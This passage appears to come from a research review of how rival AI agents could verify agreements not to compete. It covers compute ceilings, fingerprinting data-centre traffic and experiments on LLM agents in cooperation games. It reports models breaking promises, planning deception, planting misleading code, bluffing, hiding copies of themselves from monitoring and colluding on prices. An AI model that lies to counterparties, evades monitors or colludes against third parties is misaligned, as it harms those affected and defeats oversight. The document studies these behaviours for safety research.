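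With w at 0.9 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, q has to be about 20% instead of 10%. The deal also loses nearly a third of its value, because it will probably end by mistake. If the two sides instead fought for only five rounds after an alarm and then resumed cooperation, mistakes would do less harm. But because the punishment would be lighter, they would have to catch 25% of breaches even if there were no false alarms.

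Contest results are a poor way to detect a breach. If A secretly fights, B loses 96% of the time, compared with half the time if both stand down. But every contest has a loser, so the deal would end after the first round if each side quit whenever it lost. B could learn more from a long series of losses, but by then A would have benefited from several breaches.

Patience helps only if B can still punish A after the breach, because a patient agent fears punishment more but also values a permanent victory more. Suppose one undetected breach would let A win every later contract at a cost of 1, perhaps because the winner writes the rules for future bids. If B catches A in time, the two go back to ordinary fighting. With w at 0.9, B then has to catch 71% of breaches instead of 10%, and the figure never falls below 68%, however patient A is.

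B must also detect such a breach before it takes effect. Daley makes this point about a secret training run: discovering it after the model has been trained and copied gives the other side no warning. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of value, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But in their model, arming usually takes many short periods, so the other side has time to respond. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, but a software agent might prepare and file forty objections overnight.

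### Can computing power stand in for effort?

Nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium, and many proposals for international AI agreements would do the same with computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few factories can make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the field, lists three advantages of regulating compute: inspectors can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and engineers can measure it. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

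Such thresholds are meant to limit how capable a model is. A and B would need to limit how hard their agents work, which depends more on how much computing the agents use after training. The owners could cap the number of operations each agent carries out while working on the contract. A count of operations is harder to dispute than a judgement about which documents are attacks.

But the same amount of compute doesn't always produce the same amount of effort. Suppose both sides accept a compute ceiling equal to an effort of 1, and A then switches to a model that gets nine times as much done with each operation. A still uses the compute allowed for an effort of 1, but it has the effect of 9, so it wins nine times in ten. On average A gets 89 and B gets 9, although A has broken no rule. If both sides improved equally, the odds would stay even. Training thresholds have a similar weakness. Ansari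 describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Any ceiling based on compute would therefore need frequent revision.

A ceiling on compute also doesn't limit effort that isn't computation. If A reaches its ceiling, it can still hire lawyers. The naval treaties had the same weakness, since the great powers saved money on battleships while other kinds of arming continued.

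### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A count of operations says little about what the chips were doing. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a way for a data centre's operator to prove that no results of undeclared work had left the building. Suppose A runs its agents in such a data centre and B wants to check them:

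1. A device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents of all the traffic, and it also removes details in which A could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data.
2. B receives only the fingerprints, which don't reveal the contents. A glass splitter in the cable gives A a copy of everything sent to B, so A can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
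3. A stores the original data, which must still match the fingerprints later.
4. B picks some fingerprints at random. A has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the declared model again on the same inputs and checks that it gives the same outputs. B learns only the result.

Remote attestation requires both sides to trust a chip's maker. In this device, each side instead supplies its own processors and uses the splitters to monitor the other side's. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs, as two owners could when training a network.

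The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time. The repeated contest needs far fewer checks. When w is 0.9 and B has to catch about 10% of breaches, about 110 checks a round would be enough.

This would give B evidence that the record is complete, which A's own logs can't provide. Any objection A's agent had sent from that data centre would be in the fingerprinted traffic, so B could ask the secure facility to search all the stored data for objections and report only how many it found.

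Nobody has tested the full design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The largest remaining problem is that running a model twice on the same input can give slightly different outputs. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest operator could use to hide information. Some developers have recently made their models' outputs exactly repeatable, which would remove most of the problem if others did the same. The design mainly covers models answering requests, and the secure facility for recomputation is a separate project.

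### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari reviewed 20 methods for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and sorted them by readiness. Some methods appear in more than one group because a simple version exists but a secure one doesn't.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres; cloud providers' billing records; measurements of power use; export controls on chips |
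| Needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks on cloud customers; registers of chips; locating a chip by how long its signals take |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips; proofs of how somebody trained a model; attestation that a state couldn't defeat |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments sign |

The methods that a treaty between rival states would need most are among the least mature. Meters inside chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Requiring the meters would be possible because chip production depends on so few factories, but that may no longer be true by then.

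MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, makes a similar distinction in its *Summary* of a 2024 report on verifying AI agreements. It thinks inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately, but that secure chips need more work, as do methods that infer what a data centre is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that programs can already recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody is trying to fool them.

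Some of the simpler methods may be enough for A and B, because they don't need protection against a foreign intelligence service. If both rent their computing from the same cloud company, its billing records would show how much each agent used. This would work only if the company agreed to share the totals and each side did all its work there.

### Hardware that nobody declared

Every method of monitoring a data centre depends on knowing that it exists. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the last is the most likely to fail. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover finding hidden chips.

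Larger computing sites are easier to detect. A site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, a program that searched such images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could keep 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

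This may be tolerable for a treaty about training the largest models, as long as training them takes more chips than anyone could hide. But breaking a stand-down agreement takes far fewer chips, because a second copy of A's agent needs only part of one server or a cloud account rented by a friend of A's owner. Checks on A's declared computers would miss that copy, as the Airlock would, so q for this kind of breach depends entirely on other evidence, such as an informant or a careless payment.

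### Permitted work with a hostile purpose

Even if B could monitor every chip perfectly, it might not know whether A was keeping the deal. Suppose the record shows that A's agent spent a week studying how the government scores bids. The agent may have been improving A's bid, which the deal allows, or looking for grounds to disqualify B's. B can use recomputation to confirm that the declared model produced this analysis from the declared inputs, but not to learn what A's owner means to do with it. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to a later stage to determine whether work is permitted, and somebody has to write the rules for that stage and apply them.

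Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, states may do better to limit how others use it than to limit the technology itself. A and B could agree not to file objections to each other's bids, without limiting or inspecting each other's computers. If the government office tells each bidder about objections to its bid, B would notice every breach by A without learning anything about A's business.

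The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe say, is that B can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for companies that meet every month, since near-certain detection deters an agent that cares even moderately about the next round. It isn't acceptable for a single contract unless the office lets B answer the objection before deciding. A could also still lobby officials in private.

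## How do today's AI agents behave when they can make such deals?

The calculations so far assume that A and B work out which choice earns the most and then take it. LLM agents might instead keep a promise that costs them money, or break one without noticing. Since late 2025, several research groups have put LLM agents into games where they can exchange promises, offer truces, sign contracts or read each other's programs. In many of these games, as in the contest between A and B, each player gains by defecting but all do badly if everyone defects.

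### Promises that nobody enforces

In the simplest kind of deal, each agent announces what it will do and faces no penalty for doing something else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with such announcements. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone would be better off if they all ordered the cheap one. The researchers told a model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five.

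On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

This average mixes breaches that hurt the group with breaches that don't. An agent that breaks a stand-down agreement raises its own payoff from 49 to 71.15 but lowers the combined payoff from 98 to 74. Shi and colleagues call this a selfish breach. The models made selfish breaches in 38.4% of the cases where they could, compared with 72.9% for breaches that would benefit the model without harming the group. The models therefore showed some restraint, but selfish breaches were most common in the two games most like the contest, the Diner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared fund.

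GPT-5.1 then rated the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises by how aware of the breach each explanation seemed. For most models, the majority of explanations either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any change from it. If A searched the reasoning of B's agent for words like "betray", A would miss most breaches of this kind. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the breach and not mentioned it.

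The experiment probably exaggerates how often agents would break a real deal. The models had not chosen their promises, faced no later round in which others could punish them, and were told to maximize their own payoff. An owner who wanted its agent to keep its promises could instruct it to do so.

### Agents that choose their own promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed two of these limits in a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (2026). Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards, each agent saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

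No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game, but 61.9% in one where somebody must volunteer to take a loss for the group. So A can't infer that an agent will keep a stand-down agreement because it kept its promises in one kind of game.

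Most of the breaches were planned. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agent was following a private plan it had written before making its announcement in over 90% of breaches. Shi and colleagues caution that the plans are text the model produced and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The number of broken promises is also a poor measure of the harm they do. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each per round, almost the 3.00 that full cooperation brings. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00.

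Playing repeatedly made some agents more honest but no more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, about 90% of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2.00. In the contest, this would be like A and B each truthfully announcing that they will fight.

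Agents from different developers could also interpret the same announcement differently. The Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish when others said they would, as if an announcement were binding. The Claude agents ordered the expensive one anyway. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62 each, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Its position was like that of an agent that stands down because its opponent has promised to, and gets 2.85.

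### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a game with the same ranking of outcomes as the contest. In each period, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played against copies of themselves. Chupilkin ran each version of the game described below 80 times.

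| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown number of periods, able to send messages | 42.5% |

When agents know which period will be the last, the result matches what game theory predicts. In the last period, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it attacks. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, or in the eighth, and so on back to the first. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. A and B would therefore do better to agree to stand down indefinitely than for a fixed number of contracts.

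There were 34 attacks in the version with non-binding messages and 52 in the version without messages. The whole reduction came in the first period, which had 33 attacks with messages and 51 without. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, so reading them cannot explain the reduction. The prospect of being able to talk may have made the agents more peaceful, but the experiment gives almost no evidence about whether their promises did.

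The percentages also depend heavily on which models were tested. Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in either of the two-agent versions with an unknown ending.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues let agents declare their next attacks in a game where players compete for resources they all need to survive. The declarations made players less likely to die out, but didn't stop the fighting. Agents lied in some declarations even when they had no permission to lie.

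### A ceasefire that permits a secret build-up

Agents may also refuse a truce for good reasons. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player war game. Each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A player needs a finished silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base to launch the bomb. Neither player ever sees how much uranium the other has. Players can send messages and propose three kinds of deal.

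| Proposal | Terms | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | No ordinary attacks for three turns | 3 of 46 |
| Peace | The match ends in a draw | 1 of 14 |
| Ultimatum | The other side surrenders for half a point | 3 of 59 |

The ceasefire doesn't stop either side from mining uranium or launching the bomb, which decided 46 of the 54 matches. A launch during the ceasefire requires six more units, but that doesn't discourage a player from stockpiling for the turn after the ceasefire ends. The other side can't send tanks to destroy the silo during the ceasefire, so a player that accepts one gives up its main defence against the most likely way to lose.

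A and B could make the same mistake. Suppose they agree to file no objections until the day before the government decides, but the truce lets either side prepare objections in secret. If A prepares 8 units' worth and files them on the last day, A gets 81 and B gets 9. B would have got 25 by fighting from the start, so it should refuse the truce if it thinks A is more than 60% likely to do this. It should expect A to do so, because the truce allows it and A gains from it. B would need a truce that also covers preparation, and a way to check that A complies.

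Ricci thinks the low acceptance rate suggests that the models recognized the danger of giving the other side time to build. The evidence is weak, because they rejected peace offers and ultimatums about as often, and those don't carry that danger. The models may have been refusing nearly every proposal regardless of the risk.

Refusing peace was usually sensible for a different reason, the scoring. A win scores three points, a draw one and a loss nothing, and fighting itself doesn't lower a player's score. Two evenly matched players can therefore each expect 1.5 points from fighting on but only 1 from peace. A player should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below about a third. The one player that accepted was far behind in uranium. Its opponent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had threatened to launch, saying that it had 25 units when it had 24.

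The matches have other limits. Ricci changed the rules several times while collecting the matches, the pairings were uneven, and no pair of models played often enough for a reliable comparison. The prompt also included tactical advice that encouraged scouting and tank attacks.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Enforcement makes a large difference. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation using the same models and games. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in every possible combination, with instructions to maximize their own points.

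With no mechanism in place, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% and see what each did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players meet a new partner each round. In one variant they see the partner's recent record, and in a fuller one they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
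- **Mediation:** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can in theory support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, as A and B both prefer 49 to 25, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough. In all but the simpler reputation variant, the players' strategies also remain an equilibrium at every later stage, so no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium the players will reach.

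The mechanisms performed very differently in practice. In the table below, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column converts the first score into the contest's payoffs, where 0 corresponds to 25 and 1 to 49.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection | Equivalent payoff in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 26.7 |
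| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated | 30.4 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated | 32.7 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 39.1 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 41.7 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 44.2 |

The temptation to cheat was realistic. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating a cooperative opponent gains a player as much as mutual cooperation does, and in the contest it gains 92% as much. With only four games, though, the ranking is uncertain, and the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap.

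In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did best because they are easy to understand. A contract states the consequences of each action, while a player using reputations has to work out what a stranger's history means. Players cooperated less when they had more history, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde stresses that these results apply to particular versions of each mechanism. Reputations might work better if the agents first agreed on what counts as bad behaviour.

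The agents also had to write the deals, and they were fairly good at it. Each one proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. Mediators scored lower, mainly because the weaker models often failed to use them. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing its decision to the mediator as the best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

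Agents can score well on average even when the terms are unequal. Under contracts, the version of Gemini that didn't reason before acting scored 1.138, more than it would have got from full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to players that then defected. An owner whose agent negotiates badly could therefore end up with an enforceable contract on poor terms.

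### When users switch to the winners

The scores "after selection" come from a simulation in which the models that earn the most become more common, as they would if users gradually abandoned agents that do badly. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated much, and nearly all cooperation disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that played badly, and almost all the remaining models cooperated.

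This suggests that competition between developers does not necessarily destroy stand-down agreements once somebody enforces them. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were, without adding new ones. If cheating were advantageous, a developer could train an agent to find gaps in contracts or to pass A's checks and then fight, and the population included no such agent. The test shows that contracts can hold up when users choose among ordinary models, but it is much harder for them to hold up against an owner who tries to defeat them.

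### Submitting programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether LLM agents can use program equilibrium, in which programs read each other before acting. They first checked whether models could understand the programs' code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

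The 84% accuracy is well above chance. If errors were equally common for cooperative and hostile programs, it would mean an advantage of 68 percentage points, more than the 48 A needs to make honesty B's better choice. But people wrote these programs to play the game, not to fool a reader. A program that deliberately hid its hostile behaviour would be a harder test, as would a neural network.

The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs and revise them over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone (the cooperative type), and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents planted misleading code but didn't earn much more than their opponents. When more successful types were allowed to spread, the cooperative and deceptive types could both persist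 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the pure payoff maximizers took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

It is hard to tell how much the code-reading contributed, because each program played ten moves against its opponent and could cooperate by copying the opponent's last move instead. The agents seem to have discovered this. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents began to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds. A and B could not copy earlier moves, because they meet only once, over a single contract. The researchers also did not formally verify the programs, so nobody proved that any of them would cooperate.

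### Submitting written policies

Glass replaces programs with plain English in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game. Each player submits a short document explaining how it will treat others. One player at a time gets 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps everything. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what that player's policy requires.

Of the nine policies in the tournament, Mirror did best. It shares with exactly those players that would share with it. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last. When two Mirrors meet, they could consistently either share with each other or take from each other, because each copies the other. DupocBot resolves a similar circularity with Löb's theorem. In the tournament, the model that read the policies chose sharing.

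Two policies that punish defectors took from each other, even though both would cooperate with ordinary cooperators. One took from players that were generous to exploiters, and the other took from any player that would exploit a generous one.

Cooperation required a smaller sacrifice relative to its benefit in this game than in the contest. Given how Glass values money, receiving one share made up for giving about five. In the contest, the same ratio is about 2.1 (46.15 divided by 22.15). Glass varied the payoffs and found that conditional cooperation won once the ratio was slightly above 1. The contest's ratio is above that threshold, which is encouraging for A and B.

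Different models also mostly agreed about what the policies meant. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings, and two other models reached the same decision in 97.5% and 96.3% of them. Written policies might therefore be a practical way for A and B to state their terms, because a harmless rewording wouldn't ruin the deal as it does for programs that require an exact copy.

But the model in the tournament acted as a judge with no money at stake, and its decision always took effect. Glass suggests that models that defect against an unknown opponent would cooperate if they could read its policy. The tournament doesn't test this, because no agent had to follow its own policy when it could gain by doing otherwise. Stating a policy doesn't ensure that an agent follows it, since the agents that announced their actions broke 56.6% of those announcements. A and B would need something like an Airlock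 to carry out the policies they submitted.

### Similarity scores

Two agents might also cooperate because they know they think alike. If A believes that B will probably make the same choice it does, A may treat its own decision to stand down as evidence that B will stand down too. If the two choices match with probability s, A expects 2.85 + 46.15s from standing down and 71.15 − 46.15s from fighting, so standing down is better when s is at least 74%. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, since A's choice doesn't cause B's.

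Tewolde describes a preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which LLM agents received a score for how similar they were to their opponent. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score was arbitrary or came from a meaningful comparison of the models' decisions. The agents also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models.

Agents that respond to a random score are easy to exploit. B's owner could show A's agent a high score, wait for it to stand down, and then have B's agent fight. The score would help only if A could check how it was calculated and it measured how B's agent behaves in similar contests. Even then, a hostile twin could earn the same score as an honest agent.

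### What the games leave out

In theory, stand-down agreements are difficult mostly because of hidden effort, unknown baselines and helpers working elsewhere. None of these studies tests an agreement that must handle all three, and most use setups where none of these problems arises.

In CoopEval, the software running the game has a full record of what everyone did, so every contract applies without anyone having to prove a breach. In the contest, a fine of 25 deters an agent from fighting openly only if the other side detects at least 89% of breaches. The uranium in Ricci's war game comes closest to hidden effort, but the ceasefire never limited uranium, so no player had to hide or detect a breach. The agents in *When Agents Lie* could break their promises in private, but at the end of the round everyone learned what they had done.

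No agent in these games has to prove what it would have done without a deal, because the players know the payoffs and can work out that a self-interested opponent would defect. So no agent can claim a baseline of 50 when the truth is 25, or take payment for dropping an attack it never planned. The experiments therefore test factual trust and offer almost no evidence on counterfactual trust.

The agents also can't recruit help. Each one controls a single player with a fixed list of moves, and can't start a copy of itself or pay a lobbyist. A contract that binds the player therefore binds everything acting for the agent.

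An experiment closer to the contest would give each agent a private budget, a private cost of effort and a second account that its opponent can't see. The agents would negotiate ceilings or cuts, choose how much to spend on inspections, and then compete. The researchers could also run the same agents without a deal and compare their true baselines with the ones they had claimed. They could tell some agents to cheat, to test how well the agreements hold up against an owner who wants to break them. They would need to repeat the tests regularly as new models come out. CoopEval used GPT-5.2, but players in Ricci's June 2026 matches could already use GPT-5.5.

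### Who pays when rivals stop competing?

The scores in these experiments count only what the players earn. In a real contest, someone else may benefit from the players' efforts against each other. When A and B both stand down, they save 48 between them, but the government may lose useful information about the two bids.

If each unit of effort is worth 0.5 to the government, the government loses 24 from the agreement, but the three parties together gain 24. If each unit is worth 1.5, the government loses 72 and the three parties together lose 24. A and B's gains are the same in both cases, so they have the same reason to sign.

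One of CoopEval's games shows how easily cooperation can become collusion. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, each player gets the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. The players get the top cooperation score when both name $5. If they were shops, this would be price fixing, and their customers would pay higher prices. The game has no customers, so the score doesn't count this harm.

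Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion. Selection could spread it, since agents that fix prices successfully would earn more for their owners and attract more users. Better verification would also help these agents collude. Members of a price-fixing ring are tempted to undercut the others in secret, and reliable inspection would remove that temptation, just as it would stop A from secretly filing objections.

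Tewolde lists as an open question whether any mechanism can support useful cooperation without also making harmful collusion easier. A contract between two litigants to spend less could look the same as one between two bidders, so someone outside the deal would have to judge whether it is cooperation or collusion.
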